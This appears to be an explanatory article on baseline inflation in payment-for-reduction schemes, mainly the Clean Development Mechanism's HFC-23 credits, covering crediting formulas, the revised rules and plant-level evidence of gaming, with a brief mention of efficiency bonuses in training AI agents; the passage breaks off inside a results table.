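# Baseline inflation in carbon offset and efficiency-reward schemes

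## Paying for reductions against a baseline

In the mid-2000s the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, began to reward chemical plants in developing countries for destroying HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as waste when a plant makes the refrigerant HCFC-22. Schneider, Graichen and Matz (2005) calculated in *Implications of the CDM on other Conventions* that credits for destroying the gas could bring in more money than the refrigerant cost to produce. The payments therefore gave plants a reason to make more HFC-23. Schneider (2011) later found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that plants formed significantly less of it in periods when they could claim no credits for destroying it.

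The CDM is one of many schemes that pay people for emitting, using or spending less than they would have without the payment. What would have happened without the payment is called business as usual. Nobody can observe it once the payment exists, so schemes measure reductions against an estimate of it, called the baseline. Regulators often calculate the baseline from records of an earlier stretch of time, the baseline period. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that for most of the HFC-23 plants this period ran through 2004, although the programme became public in 2003. Managers therefore had a year or more in which they could raise their baselines by producing extra waste. Raising the baseline above business as usual by one's own conduct is called baseline inflation.

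The Kyoto Protocol capped the emissions of industrialised countries but not those of developing countries. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a developer in an uncapped country could cut emissions, have an independent auditor certify the cut, and receive a carbon credit called a certified emission reduction (CER) for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent is the amount of any greenhouse gas that warms the climate as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. A government or company under a cap could buy the CER and emit one tonne more at home. The trade leaves world emissions unchanged and lowers the cost of limiting them if the cut is real, but raises world emissions by a tonne if it is not.

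In demand response, electricity companies pay customers to use less than their baseline during events, which are stated times when supply is short. Developers can also use baselines when training AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. A common way to train them is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes actions with high reward more likely. The program's learned rule for choosing actions is its policy. A developer can add an efficiency bonus, which is extra reward for using less time, computing power, money or text than a baseline.

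### The payment formula

Write p for the price per unit, B for the baseline and E for the measured level of emissions, electricity use or computing. The participant receives

payment = p × (B − E)

which multiplies out to

payment = pB − pE

The term pE is what a level price would collect, meaning a charge of p on every unit with no baseline. If B is fixed, the participant receives the term pB whatever it does. A firm deciding whether to emit one more tonne compares the profit on that tonne with p, and adding a constant to its income does not change the comparison. In symbols, a firm that earns π(E) from emitting E chooses E to maximise π(E) + pB − pE. It stops where π′(E) = p, as it would under a level price. This holds for any firm that takes part and ends up below its baseline. Anything distinctive about these schemes must therefore come from how B is set.

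Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes a year in business as usual, and the price, p, is $10 a tonne. The factory can cut 20 tonnes a year at $4 a tonne, and further cuts cost $15 a tonne. Payments begin in year 2. With the baseline, B, fixed at 100 tonnes, the factory makes only the $4 cuts. Each year it receives $200, spends $80 and is $120 better off. If it were instead charged $10 for every tonne it emitted, it would make the same cuts and pay $800 a year on the remaining 80 tonnes. The factory is therefore $1,000 a year better off under the baseline scheme, which equals pB.

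Now let B be last year's emissions. Suppose the factory can emit up to 30 extra tonnes in year 1 by running its equipment badly, which wastes $3 of material per extra tonne. Each extra tonne raises next year's payment by $10, so the factory emits all 30.

| | Year 1 emissions | Year 2 emissions | Tonnes paid for | Factory's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 100 | 100 | 0 | $0 |
| Baseline fixed at 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | $120 |
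| Baseline set by year 1 | 130 | 80 | 50 | $330 |

The buyer pays for 50 tonnes of reductions, of which 20 are real. Over the two years, the factory emits 210 tonnes, ten more than it would have without the scheme. If the 50 tonnes become carbon credits and capped companies use them to emit more, total emissions reach 260 tonnes, compared with 200 without the scheme. With the fixed baseline, the same trade would have left the total at 200.

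If the rule continues, with each year's emissions becoming the next year's baseline, it also weakens the incentive to cut. A tonne emitted in year 2 costs the factory $10 immediately but earns back $10 in year 3. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the effective price of that tonne is about 48 cents, far too little to justify a cut that costs $4 every year. In year 1, before payments begin, an extra tonne costs the factory only the wasted material, which is why the factory's behaviour in the baseline period matters so much.

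The baseline, B, can also change with output. Some schemes multiply a fixed emission rate, b, by the quantity produced, Q, so that the baseline grows with the business. The payment is then pbQ − pE, and every extra unit of product earns pb. Fischer (2004), in *Project-Based Mechanisms for Emissions Reductions*, explains that this rule subsidizes production, which weakens the incentive to cut emissions by producing less. She grants that the subsidy may help in some cases, such as where a poorly regulated monopoly supplies too little electricity. The HFC-23 credits also grew with refrigerant output, up to a limit.

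### Taxing emissions and subsidising reductions

Economists were comparing charges on pollution with payments for reducing it decades before anyone traded carbon credits. Cropper and Oates (1992), in their survey *Environmental Economics*, explain that a subsidy of 10 cents for each pound of sulphur a firm avoids emitting creates the same opportunity cost as a tax of 10 cents on each pound it emits, so a regulator can use either. Polluters prefer the subsidy, and Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Taxes versus subsidies*, compare the polluters' request to that of a holdup man who asks his victims to pay for him to go straight, though they grant that a factory may have a fair case if the town grew up around it.

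The equivalence covers a firm that already exists and will stay in business. A tax lowers profits in the polluting industry and a subsidy raises them, so over the years a tax drives firms out and a subsidy draws them in. Baumol and Oates were the first to see that a subsidy could therefore cut each firm's emissions and still raise the industry's. Kohn's *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions* explains how, using a simple case in which emissions are proportional to output and firms have no cleaning equipment. Before the subsidy, firms just break even. Once it is offered, each firm cuts its output to collect it and makes a profit, which attracts new firms until competition removes the profit. The product's price must then be lower than before the subsidy, because at a higher price some firms would refuse the subsidy, expand and earn a profit. Customers buy more at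 the lower price, so the industry produces and emits more.

The result is not general. Kohn cites simulations by Stuart Mestelman in which total emissions fell, either because firms became cleaner per unit as they shrank or because new firms bid up the cost of scarce managers. Cleaning equipment can also prevent a rise. But the case shows how hard it is to meet the condition "if B is fixed", because a firm that receives pB only while it is in business has a reason to open or stay open. Cropper and Oates describe a remedy by Gene Mumy, in which firms pay a tax on emissions above a baseline and receive a subsidy for emissions below it. New firms get a baseline of zero, while an existing firm may sell its right to the subsidy or keep collecting it after closing down. Nobody gains a larger pB by opening a plant or keeping one open, so the scheme is fully efficient.

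A regulator may find it hard to hold to such a rule even with perfect information. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) models a developer who decides whether to build a plant and a CDM board that then decides whether to issue credits. Suppose the plant would emit 100 tonnes, or 10 with abatement equipment. The developer's best alternative would emit 5 tonnes and is more profitable than the plant unless credits are available. The board knows all this and would rather the developer did not build. Once the plant is built, however, the board must choose between 100 tonnes without credits and 10 tonnes with them, so it issues the credits. The developer foresees this and builds. Emissions are 10 tonnes instead of 5, and the board has certified a reduction of 90 tonnes.

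Calel argues that repeating the game would not help, because developers do best by always building, and concludes that the board needs a way to commit itself to refusing credits. The HFC-23 case is a partial counterexample, because the board could commit itself by excluding a whole class of plants in advance, which was simpler than judging each one after construction. Schneider and his co-authors warned in 2005 that investors might build HCFC-22 plants only for the credits, and by February of that year the board had restricted its method to existing plants. The restriction did not address how those plants ran their reactors.

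### Three sources of over-crediting

Over-crediting means paying for more reduction than took place. Baseline inflation is one source of it. The factory above, for example, inflated its baseline by 30 tonnes through its conduct in year 1. Fischer saw this danger before the CDM issued its first credits. She advised basing historical baselines on years before the scheme began, and forecast baselines on factors that participants cannot manipulate.

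Adverse selection, which requires no manipulation, is the tendency of a scheme to attract those whose baselines are already too generous. For example, a regulator might give ten factories a baseline of 100 tonnes each, when five would emit 80 tonnes under business as usual and five would emit 120. The baselines are right on average, but a factory at 80 can collect $200 a year for changing nothing, while a factory at 120 must cut 20 tonnes before it earns anything and will stay out unless cuts are very cheap. If only the cleaner five join, the regulator pays for 100 tonnes and gets no reduction.

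Fischer writes that "although actual emissions can be verified, actual reductions cannot." In other fields, a regulator can get firms to reveal private information by offering a menu of contracts, each pairing a price with a quantity, from which different firms choose differently. The body that certifies carbon credits cannot do this because it sets only the baseline. The market sets the price, and every firm prefers a larger baseline whatever its true plans.

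Her model compares the remaining rules. Firms differ in their emissions and in how much they would profit from a clean technology. With her illustrative values, a tenth of firms would invest without any credits. If each firm's own past emissions serve as its baseline, half of firms invest, which is the efficient share, but a fifth of the credits go to reductions that would have happened anyway. An industry-average baseline gives the dirtiest firms too little reason to join and overpays the cleaner ones. A project-by-project forecast falls between the two and costs more to prepare. Letting participants choose between their own record and the industry average works worst, with certified reductions 1.4 times the actual ones. These figures depend on an assumed spread of firms and are not estimates of what the CDM did. The last arrangement's ranking hardly depends on them, though, because every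 firm would pick the larger baseline.

Baselines can still be wrong when nobody manipulates them and everybody joins, because fuel prices, exchange rates and demand change business as usual in ways that neither the firm nor the regulator foresees. These errors can also cause under-crediting, where a plant cuts more than it gets paid for. Munnings and colleagues argue that this happened on a large scale with HFC-23, because the baselines stayed flat while the refrigerant business grew. For twelve plants in China and Mexico, they estimate that under-crediting nearly cancelled over-crediting. The estimate depends heavily on projections of what the plants would have emitted without the CDM. For developing countries as a whole, their projections for 2002 to 2013 range from 84,000 to 145,000 tonnes of HFC-23, mainly because of different assumptions about how many plants would have installed incinerators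 on their own.

Fixing one source of over-crediting can worsen another. If a regulator sets the baseline using data from before anyone had heard of the scheme, factories cannot inflate it. But the older the data, the further business-as-usual emissions may have drifted from them, and any factory whose emissions have since fallen, for whatever reason, gets a generous baseline.

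## How HFC-23 credits were calculated and what they were worth

### How the gas forms

A refrigerant plant makes HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, using an antimony catalyst. Each chloroform molecule has three chlorine atoms, which the reaction replaces with fluorine one at a time. Two replacements produce HCFC-22, and a third turns it into HFC-23, which has almost no market. Irving and Branscombe explain in *HFC-23 Emissions from HCFC-22 Production* that the plant cools the vapour leaving the reactor so that partly reacted molecules condense and return to it. HFC-23, which boils at −82 °C, stays a gas, and plants usually vented it.

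The waste ratio, the tonnes of HFC-23 formed per tonne of HCFC-22, depends partly on how the operator runs the reactor. Higher pressure and more catalyst raise it, and temperature, feed rates and the age of the catalyst also affect it. According to Irving and Branscombe, American plants had ratios of up to 3 or 4 per cent if they had not tuned their process to reduce the waste, and about 1.5 to 3 per cent if they had. One DuPont plant reached 1.37 per cent. Plants have a commercial reason to tune their process, because chloroform that turns into HFC-23 cannot be sold as HCFC-22.

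Tuning cannot bring the ratio to zero, so eliminating the emissions requires destroying the gas. Most CDM plants burned it with air and steam at more than 1,200 °C, then neutralised the resulting acids with lime. In tests at one plant, the incinerator destroyed more than 99.996 per cent of the HFC-23.

### The crediting formula

The CDM's Executive Board approved a method for crediting this destruction, AM0001, in July 2003. Its Methodologies Panel, or Meth Panel, drafted the technical rules. An early draft, the CDM Meth Panel's *Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams*, contains the formula that later versions kept. In simplified notation, a plant's credits for a year are

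credits = 11,700 × (H − R) − D

H is the tonnes of HFC-23 the plant destroys, and R is the tonnes the law already requires it to destroy. Developing countries typically had no such law, so R was zero. D is the emissions the destruction causes, mainly through burning fuel and using electricity. *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005), a technical paper by the secretariat of the UN climate convention, puts D at 3 to 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of HFC-23, which is negligible compared with 11,700.

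The panel added a limit so that operators could not earn more by deliberately producing more waste:

H ≤ w × Q

Q is the plant's output of HCFC-22, and w is the cut-off ratio, the highest ratio of HFC-23 waste to HCFC-22 output for which the plant could earn credits. The plant earned nothing for any HFC-23 it destroyed beyond w × Q.

AM0001 uses the word "baseline" for R, but H serves as B in the payment formula, because the method treats all the gas a plant destroys, up to the limit, as gas it would otherwise have formed and vented. An operator could therefore influence its baseline in every year it earned credits, as well as in the baseline period that set w.

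The factor of 11,700 converts HFC-23 into carbon dioxide equivalent, based on warming over 100 years. It came from a 1995 scientific assessment, and the Kyoto Protocol's rules fixed it through 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked* (2024) gives a newer value of 14,700. By that figure, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 prevented about a quarter more warming than was credited, which makes up for some of the over-crediting.

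### What a plant could earn

A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, all of it eligible for credits, forms 300 tonnes of HFC-23 at a waste ratio of 3 per cent. Multiplying by 11,700 gives 3.51 million CERs. If the operator tunes the reactor to cut the ratio to 1.5 per cent, it earns half as many CERs.

The table values each CER at $10. The running cost of destroying HFC-23, $0.08 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, comes from *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, a request by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch to change the method. The cost of making HCFC-22, $1.70 a kilogram, is an assumption from *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects* (Schneider, Graichen and Stricker, 2004).

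| Plant making 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year | Waste ratio 3% | Waste ratio 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destroyed | 300 tonnes | 150 tonnes |
| CERs earned | 3.51 million | 1.755 million |
| Revenue from CERs | $35.1 million | $17.6 million |
| Running cost of destruction | $0.28 million | $0.14 million |
| Cost of making the HCFC-22 | $17 million | $17 million |

The plant also has to buy an incinerator. Munnings and colleagues put the price at about $13.6 million, which the plant with a 3 per cent ratio would recover in under five months. The UNFCCC's *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities* (2011) gives a lower range of $2 million to $8 million, and cites total costs, including the investment, of $0.20 to $0.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. At $0.50 a tonne and a CER price of $16, revenue would be about 30 times the cost.

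Plants ordinarily had a commercial reason to limit HFC-23 waste, but the credits were worth far more than the product lost. By molecular weight, the chloroform used up in making a tonne of HFC-23 could have made about 1.24 tonnes of HCFC-22, worth roughly $2,100 at $1.70 a kilogram. The same tonne earned $117,000 in credits at $10 each, more than 50 times as much.

China, which had 11 of the 19 projects, taxed credit revenue at 65 per cent. A Chinese plant with the output and 3 per cent ratio above would keep about $12.3 million a year. That would cover the cost of the incinerator in a little over a year, and an extra tonne of HFC-23 would still bring in about 20 times the value of the lost refrigerant. But the credits would no longer cover the whole cost of making HCFC-22 unless the CER price rose to about $14. The tax therefore did much more to discourage plants from making unwanted refrigerant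 than from making extra waste.

### Warnings before the first credits

The Board suspended AM0001 in September 2004 and asked for public comments, more than a year before it issued the first HFC-23 credits. In their submission that October, Schneider and colleagues calculated that at a waste ratio of 4 per cent, the ceiling in the early rules, a CER price of about $4 would be enough to make a plant profitable even if it sold no refrigerant. They described 4 per cent as "worst practice". Companies that had already reduced their waste would earn fewer credits than companies that had done nothing, and a company planning a new plant would have a reason to design it for a high waste ratio.

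They also saw a problem with R, the destruction that the law already required. If a government ordered its plants to destroy all their HFC-23, R would equal H and the plants would earn no credits. The method therefore gave governments a strong reason not to regulate the gas.

In April 2005, Schneider and colleagues tested how much the net revenue from credits depended on their assumptions. With an HFC-23 to HCFC-22 ratio of 1.5 per cent, a CER price of $5 and half the credits going to the plant, the revenue covered 11 per cent of the cost of making HCFC-22. With a ratio of 2.2 per cent, a price of $10 and three-quarters of the credits, it covered 103 per cent. In their most generous case, with a ratio of 3 per cent, a price of $15 and nearly all the credits, it covered 458 per cent. The CER price, which nobody writing the rules could know in advance, made the most difference.

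The UNFCCC's technical paper, published the same month, estimated net revenue from the credits at $1.50 to $3 per kilogram of HCFC-22, when the refrigerant itself sold for $1 to $2. It also reported a warning from the public comments that producers might make extra HCFC-22 and release it into the air just to get more HFC-23 to destroy. HCFC-22 damages the ozone layer and is itself a greenhouse gas, so releasing it would do harm even if the incinerator destroyed all the HFC-23.

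Other comments played down the danger, arguing that cheaper refrigerant would hardly increase demand because refrigerant makes up less than 1 per cent of the price of new cooling equipment. This is a reasonable reply to the fear that credits would encourage people to use more HCFC-22. It does not address the warning about venting, because a producer could make HCFC-22 for the credits and release it into the air without selling any.

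Michael Wara in 2006, and the technical panel of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting substances, in a 2007 report, likewise emphasised that credit revenue could exceed the cost of making HCFC-22. By then the Board had revised the method to limit which plants could earn credits and on how much gas, but the revision did not change the price of a credit or the factor of 11,700.

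### The revised rules

The Board agreed on the revision in December 2004, which became version 3 of AM0001. Versions 4 and 5 kept its main limits. According to Munnings and colleagues, the projects they studied under versions 3 to 5 accounted for about 84 per cent of the HFC-23 expected from CDM plants, and projects under versions 1 and 2 for about 5 per cent.

| | Versions 1 and 2 | Versions 3 to 5 |
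|---|---|---|
| Eligible plants | No clear exclusion of new plants | Plants with at least three years of operation between 2000 and 2004 |
| Creditable HCFC-22 output | All of the year's output | The year's output, up to the plant's highest annual output in its last three years to 2004 |
| Cut-off ratio | The plant's lowest annual ratio in the three years before destruction began, or 4% if lower | The plant's lowest annual ratio in its last three years to 2004, or 3% if lower |
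| Cut-off ratio without adequate data | The lowest standard value, in practice 4% | 1.5% |

The Board chose 3 per cent and 1.5 per cent in response to evidence that 4 per cent was too high. Some American plants had cut their ratios to between 1.5 and 2 per cent, and atmospheric measurements suggested a world average of about 2 per cent or less. Schneider and colleagues had asked for a ceiling of 2 per cent. They had also proposed that no plant's cut-off should exceed the ratio achievable through good, economically sensible practice, regardless of the plant's history. The Board continued to base each cut-off mainly on the plant's history, with a maximum of 3 per cent.

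The default of 1.5 per cent gave operators a reason to keep good records, because a plant with a true ratio of 3 per cent and no adequate data would lose half its credits. The CDM Executive Board's *Incineration of HFC 23 waste streams* (2006), a draft of version 4, let a plant without direct measurements estimate its past waste from the materials it used and the products it made. An outside auditor had to decide whether the estimate was good enough or the default should apply.

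### What operators could still influence

An operator seeking more credits could try to raise its output, its waste ratio or the past figures that set its limits.

Under versions 1 and 2, plants could earn more credits by producing more, without limit. Version 3 capped output, which largely removed the incentive to produce more than in 2004, according to the UNFCCC's 2005 paper. Excluding new plants also made credits less likely to drive down the price of refrigerant. Schneider and colleagues explained that the full cost of new plants sets the price in a growing market, and new plants now had no credits to lower their costs.

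The cap did not prevent production for credits alone if demand fell below it. Suppose the plant in the example can sell only 8,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 but can earn credits on 10,000. At a 3 per cent ratio and $10 a CER, each of the other 2,000 tonnes costs $1,700 to make and earns $3,510 in credits, so the operator profits even if it discards them. After tax, a Chinese operator would need to sell the extra refrigerant for about $500 a tonne to break even.

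Such a fall in demand became more likely in 2007, when governments agreed to phase out HCFC-22 faster under the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries would freeze production in 2013 for uses that release the gas, and cut it by 67.5 per cent by 2025. But projects could renew their crediting for up to 21 years with caps based on output before 2005. Total demand might still not fall, because the treaty does not restrict HCFC-22 that factories turn into plastics such as PTFE, and that use was growing.

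Even if total demand did not fall, credits could shift production to plants that formed more waste. The CDM Meth Panel's 2010 *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* points out that older plants with credits could take business from newer plants without them, which probably formed less waste. Owners also had a strong incentive to keep old plants running beyond their normal lifetime, because a replacement would earn no credits.

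Another loophole involved swing plants, which can make either HCFC-22 or chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), an older family of refrigerants. The draft of version 5 of the CDM Executive Board's *Incineration of HFC 23 waste streams* converts past CFC output into an equivalent amount of HCFC-22 and adds it to the cap. A swing plant could therefore earn credits on more HCFC-22 than it had ever made. The draft also closes another loophole by applying one cap to all production lines at a site combined.

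The cut-off ratio was meant to stop operators from creating extra waste. It removed any reward for exceeding the cut-off, but a plant still earned credits for every tonne of waste below it. If the example plant had a cut-off of 3 per cent, it would lose $17.6 million a year by running at 1.5 per cent instead. The cut-off also stayed the same however much the technology improved, and most plants later ran at or just above theirs.

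The cut-off depended on each plant's own record, so it favoured plants that had been wasteful. Carbon Market Watch found past annual ratios from 1.64 to 5.44 per cent in the project documents. A plant at the 3 per cent ceiling could earn 83 per cent more credits per tonne of refrigerant than one with a cut-off of 1.64 per cent.

The remaining opportunity to inflate a baseline was in the historical data. Early versions of the method took the ratios from the three years before a plant began destroying HFC-23. A plant that started its incinerator in January 2006 would have used data from 2003 to 2005, mostly from after the Board approved the method. The revised rules excluded data from after 2004, so most plants used data from 2002 to 2004. This reduced, but did not eliminate, the data from after the scheme became public.

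The overlap gave operators limited scope to inflate the waste ratio, because the cut-off used the lowest of the three years. Extra waste in 2003 and 2004 could not raise the cut-off above the 2002 ratio, but it could keep the cut-off from falling below it. The Changshu Haike plant in China, for example, had ratios of 1.87 per cent in 2002, 1.64 per cent in 2003 and 1.84 per cent in 2004, so its cut-off was 1.64 per cent. If its ratio had stayed at 1.87 per cent throughout, the plant could have earned 14 per cent more credits in every later year.

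The output cap was easier to inflate because it used the highest of the three years, so one year of high production was enough. But the early versions of the methodology did not use past output, and the Meth Panel proposed the cap only in November 2004. To inflate it on purpose, a manager would have had to anticipate the rule, raise production in the last weeks of 2004, or overstate the plant's records later and get them past the auditor.

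Munnings and colleagues report that Wara (2008) found evidence that plants increased their HFC-23 emissions during the baseline period by changing their output or waste ratios. Some of the growth in output would have happened anyway. Munnings and colleagues cite figures showing that China's HCFC-22 production rose by nearly 50,000 tonnes a year on average between 2002 and 2010. A plant's high output in 2004 is therefore weak evidence of baseline inflation unless something else about its behaviour also suggests inflation.

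## What the plant records show, in the CDM and in Russia

To claim credits, HFC-23 plants had to file monitoring reports on how much HCFC-22 they made and how much HFC-23 they formed and destroyed. In 2010 Carbon Market Watch analysed 163 of these reports to support its request for a change to AM0001. The reports came from 17 of the 19 registered projects, because the other two had not yet received credits. Schneider found in 2011 that waste fell when plants could earn no credits, and that the CDM's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. Calel called Schneider's evidence compelling.

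The reports cover the years in which plants were earning credits, so they can show whether plants kept their waste high during that time. They provide little evidence on whether plants had raised their output or waste in the baseline period to obtain a more generous limit. Both practices count as baseline inflation, but the evidence for the first is much stronger.

### Waste ratios at the cut-off

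During the crediting years, the 17 plants ran as follows:

| Waste ratio | Number of plants |
|---|---|
| At or just above the cut-off | 11 |
| Above the cut-off when the plant could earn credits, well below it when it could not | 2 |
| Below the cut-off in the first report, above it in all later ones | 1 |
| Sometimes above the cut-off, sometimes below | 3 |

Most plants' ratios had varied far more before crediting began, so 11 of them are very unlikely to have settled at their cut-offs by chance. The Changshu 3F plant in China (project 306) had ratios of 3.62 per cent in 2002, 3.54 per cent in 2003 and 2.88 per cent in 2004, which gave it a cut-off of 2.88 per cent. According to its project document, the plant would destroy more HFC-23 than it could earn credits for, because its past ratios had been higher. But after the CDM approved the project, its ratio was 2.90 per cent in 2007 and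 2.89 per cent from 2008 to 2010. These figures appear in Carbon Market Watch's *Ethically Bankrupt*, which the Environmental Investigation Agency prepared.

Such precision suggests that the managers could control the ratio closely and were aiming for the cut-off. It does not show what the ratio would have been without credits, because waste earned credits only up to the cut-off and a manager seeking profit would move towards it from either direction. If the Changshu 3F plant would have run at 3.5 per cent without credits, the scheme reduced its waste, and all its credits were for gas it would otherwise have vented. If it would have run at 2 per cent, about 30 per cent of its credits were for waste it had no other reason to form.

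Some operators did not aim for the cut-off. Carbon Market Watch suggests that the managers of the three plants with variable ratios either did not know about the incentive or did not want to exploit it. The managers of project 449, which began below its cut-off and then stayed above it, may have learned about the incentive along the way, but a single early report is too little evidence to rule out ordinary start-up problems.

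The World Bank had a stake in the question because it had agreed to buy almost 130 million credits for €775 million from Changshu 3F and another Chinese plant. In 2010 it published a defence of the method, which, as quoted by Carbon Market Watch, cited research that put the average ratio at plants outside the CDM at 3.7 per cent. If plants without credits had higher ratios than plants with them, it would be hard to argue that credits had pushed ratios up.

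That 3.7 per cent was inferred from air samples, not measured at the plants. Researchers had used the samples to estimate the world's HFC-23 emissions, subtracted what industrialised countries reported, and attributed the rest to developing-country plants outside the CDM. The estimate would be too high if CDM plants let some gas escape or if other plants made more HCFC-22 than they reported. The lead researcher, Stephen Montzka, told the Environmental Investigation Agency that his team had not tried to verify the ratios at individual plants. In contrast to the estimate, a document from the Montreal Protocol's Executive Committee stated that newer firms with modern technology, which were mostly outside the CDM, tended to have better yields and lower emissions.

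### Periods without credits

Two plants reached their yearly limit on creditable HCFC-22 so early that they could earn no credits for an entire monitoring period. Their records from these periods are the closest the CDM data come to showing business as usual.

From December 2008 to April 2009, when the Changshu Haike plant (project 1105) could not earn credits, its ratio averaged 1.1 per cent, well below its cut-off of 1.64 per cent, although it was making about as much HCFC-22 as usual. When it could earn credits, its ratio was above the cut-off. If the plant would have run at 1.1 per cent all year without the scheme, a third of its credits were for waste it produced in order to be paid for destroying it. That would be more than a million of the 3.5 million credits it expected each year.

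The Quimobásicos plant in Mexico (project 151) also had a clearly lower ratio when it could earn no credits. But Munnings and colleagues found that after the plant reached its limit, it cut its monthly output of HCFC-22 to less than a quarter of the average. Its reactor may have formed less waste partly because it was running differently. Changshu Haike is more informative because its output was steady.

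The 1.1 per cent has other possible explanations. The five months could have coincided with a fresh batch of catalyst. The true ratio may also have been higher, because with no credits at stake the operator had less reason to capture and measure every kilogram. The reported figure is lower than the 1.37 per cent that DuPont achieved at its best plant. But the French chemical company Arkema had originally owned and run the plant and still held a share, so the operator probably had access to the expertise needed for a low ratio. Neither explanation accounts for the ratio falling at both plants just when the credits stopped. These two plants most likely produced extra waste to earn credits.

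It is much less certain how far this applies to the other plants. *Ethically Bankrupt* compares an average cut-off of 2.75 per cent with the 1 to 1.4 per cent that the best technology could achieve, and concludes that half to two-thirds of all HFC-23 credits were not legitimate. This assumes that every plant would have matched the best technology without credits, but records from before the scheme suggest otherwise. In 2002 the 12 plants that Munnings and colleagues studied averaged a ratio of 3.2 per cent, and Changshu Haike itself was at 1.87 per cent. Chloroform was evidently too cheap to make most plants pursue the lowest possible ratio.

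Ratios might have fallen even without the CDM as technology improved. Carbon Market Watch found that the weighted average at 12 plants declined between 2002 and 2008, though the simple average declined less. It interprets this as a sign that a cut-off based on old data had become too generous. But the cut-off could have caused part of the decline, because plants above it saved material by lowering their ratios to meet it.

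### Refrigerant output

Many plants made exactly as much HCFC-22 each year as they could earn credits on, or a few per cent more. The CDM's Meth Panel counted 12 plants that stopped production when they reached that limit. The clearest example is the Zhonghao Chenguang plant in China (project 767), whose crediting year began on 1 May. It made about 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its limit. It then reduced output, and in April 2008 it shut down altogether. Each year it resumed normal production on 1 May.

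The World Bank said the plants were running near full capacity. That could explain why yearly totals were near the limit, which was based on past output, but not why a plant would stop in April and restart on the first day of the new crediting year.

Munnings and colleagues suggest that maintenance or chance could explain the dips at Zhonghao Chenguang, and note that project 838 had the same crediting year but no such dips. That comparison shows only that some plants behaved differently. Their maintenance argument is stronger, because every plant has to stop at some point and loses least by stopping when its output earns no credits. The credits may therefore have determined when the plant stopped without changing how much it made over the year.

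We can't tell whether plants were making refrigerant that nobody wanted without knowing what happened to it. Three members of the CDM's Executive Board asked five projects for their monthly sales, and whether they had sold, stored or destroyed all their HCFC-22. Two other plants (projects 115 and 807) clearly did not produce as much as they could for the credits, because in several years they made less HCFC-22 than the limit allowed. Carbon Market Watch calculates that they could have profited by making more and venting it.

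Carbon Market Watch also points to the price of HCFC-22 in China, which fell from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan a tonne in 2008 even though raw materials became more expensive. Two factories said they could not make a profit at that price. A glut of refrigerant made to earn credits could explain the fall, but so could the financial crisis that year. The price doubled to 14,000 yuan between 2009 and 2010 while plants were still earning credits, which weakens the case that credits caused the fall.

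The Bank also argued that credits brought in less revenue than the refrigerant did. *Ethically Bankrupt* disputes this with figures from 2010. At €8 a credit and a ratio of 2.88 per cent, a tonne of HCFC-22 earned €2,695 in credits and sold for €1,626. But China's 65 per cent tax reduced the credit revenue to €943, so at these prices the Bank was right about Chinese plants. The tax did not apply in India, where the Bank was wrong about at least one plant owner, SRF, which reported that credits made up 66 per cent of its fluorochemical revenue in 2009.

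But even in China, the credits covered most of the roughly €1,026 in raw materials needed to make a tonne of HCFC-22, so a plant could have kept producing at refrigerant prices far below what it would otherwise have needed to stay open.

### Evidence from the baseline period

The main evidence that plants raised their baselines in advance comes from Michael Wara. As Munnings and colleagues report, he compared output at seven CDM plants with a forecast for developing countries. Output at the plants grew by 25 per cent a year between 2002 and 2004, against a forecast of 16.5 per cent. This growth raised the plants' limits for every later year.

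Plants could have grown faster than forecast for other reasons. Carbon Market Watch, which has no reason to defend the plants, attributes the growth in developing countries' HCFC-22 production up to 2007 mainly to rising incomes and the replacement of CFCs. Most of the growth also came before anyone had proposed a limit based on past output.

Wara and Schneider both also suspected that plants had kept their waste ratios near 3 per cent during the baseline period, and the average was close to that figure. But the Board had not yet chosen 3 per cent as the ceiling when the plants were running in 2002 and 2003, so they could hardly have aimed for it then, although someone reconstructing the records later could have.

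Munnings and colleagues checked the ratios at 12 plants and found that only three rose between 2003 and 2004, when managers first had a reason to raise them. None of the three increases affected a cut-off. At two of the plants the lower 2003 ratio set the cut-off, and at the third every ratio was above the 3 per cent ceiling. The other nine plants reduced their ratios in 2004 by an average of about 0.3 percentage points. They might have reduced them further without the prospect of credits, but nobody has data to test this.

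Total HFC-23 does not point to inflation either. At the 12 plants it grew by 29.4 per cent between 2002 and 2004, slightly less than the 31.3 per cent forecast for developing countries. From 2003 to 2004 it grew by only 5.5 per cent, against a forecast of 13.5 per cent. This is the opposite of what one would expect if managers had responded to the scheme's announcement in 2003 by creating more waste. They could still have raised output while reducing waste per tonne. Overall, there is some reason to suspect inflated output limits and almost none to suspect inflated cut-off ratios.

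### Reductions that earned no credits

Munnings and colleagues based their estimate that under-crediting nearly cancelled over-crediting on 12 plants from 2006 to 2013. They took each plant's emissions in 2002, before the scheme was public, and projected how these would have grown without it. They compared this projection with the limit on how much HFC-23 the plant could be paid for. If the limit was higher, the difference was over-crediting. If the projection was higher, the difference was under-crediting, a reduction that earned no credits.

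They used three projections:

- In the low scenario, plants would have begun installing incinerators on their own in 2005, and all of them would have done so by 2015.
- In the middle scenario, emissions would have grown by a quarter by 2007 and then stayed level. The chemist Archie McCulloch, an expert on HFC-23, suggested this as a reasonable path for a single plant.
- In the high scenario, nobody would have installed incinerators and emissions would have nearly tripled between 2002 and 2013.

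The table gives their results for the scheme as the CDM ran it, in tonnes of HFC-23.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-crediting | 11,484 | 5,926 | 187 |
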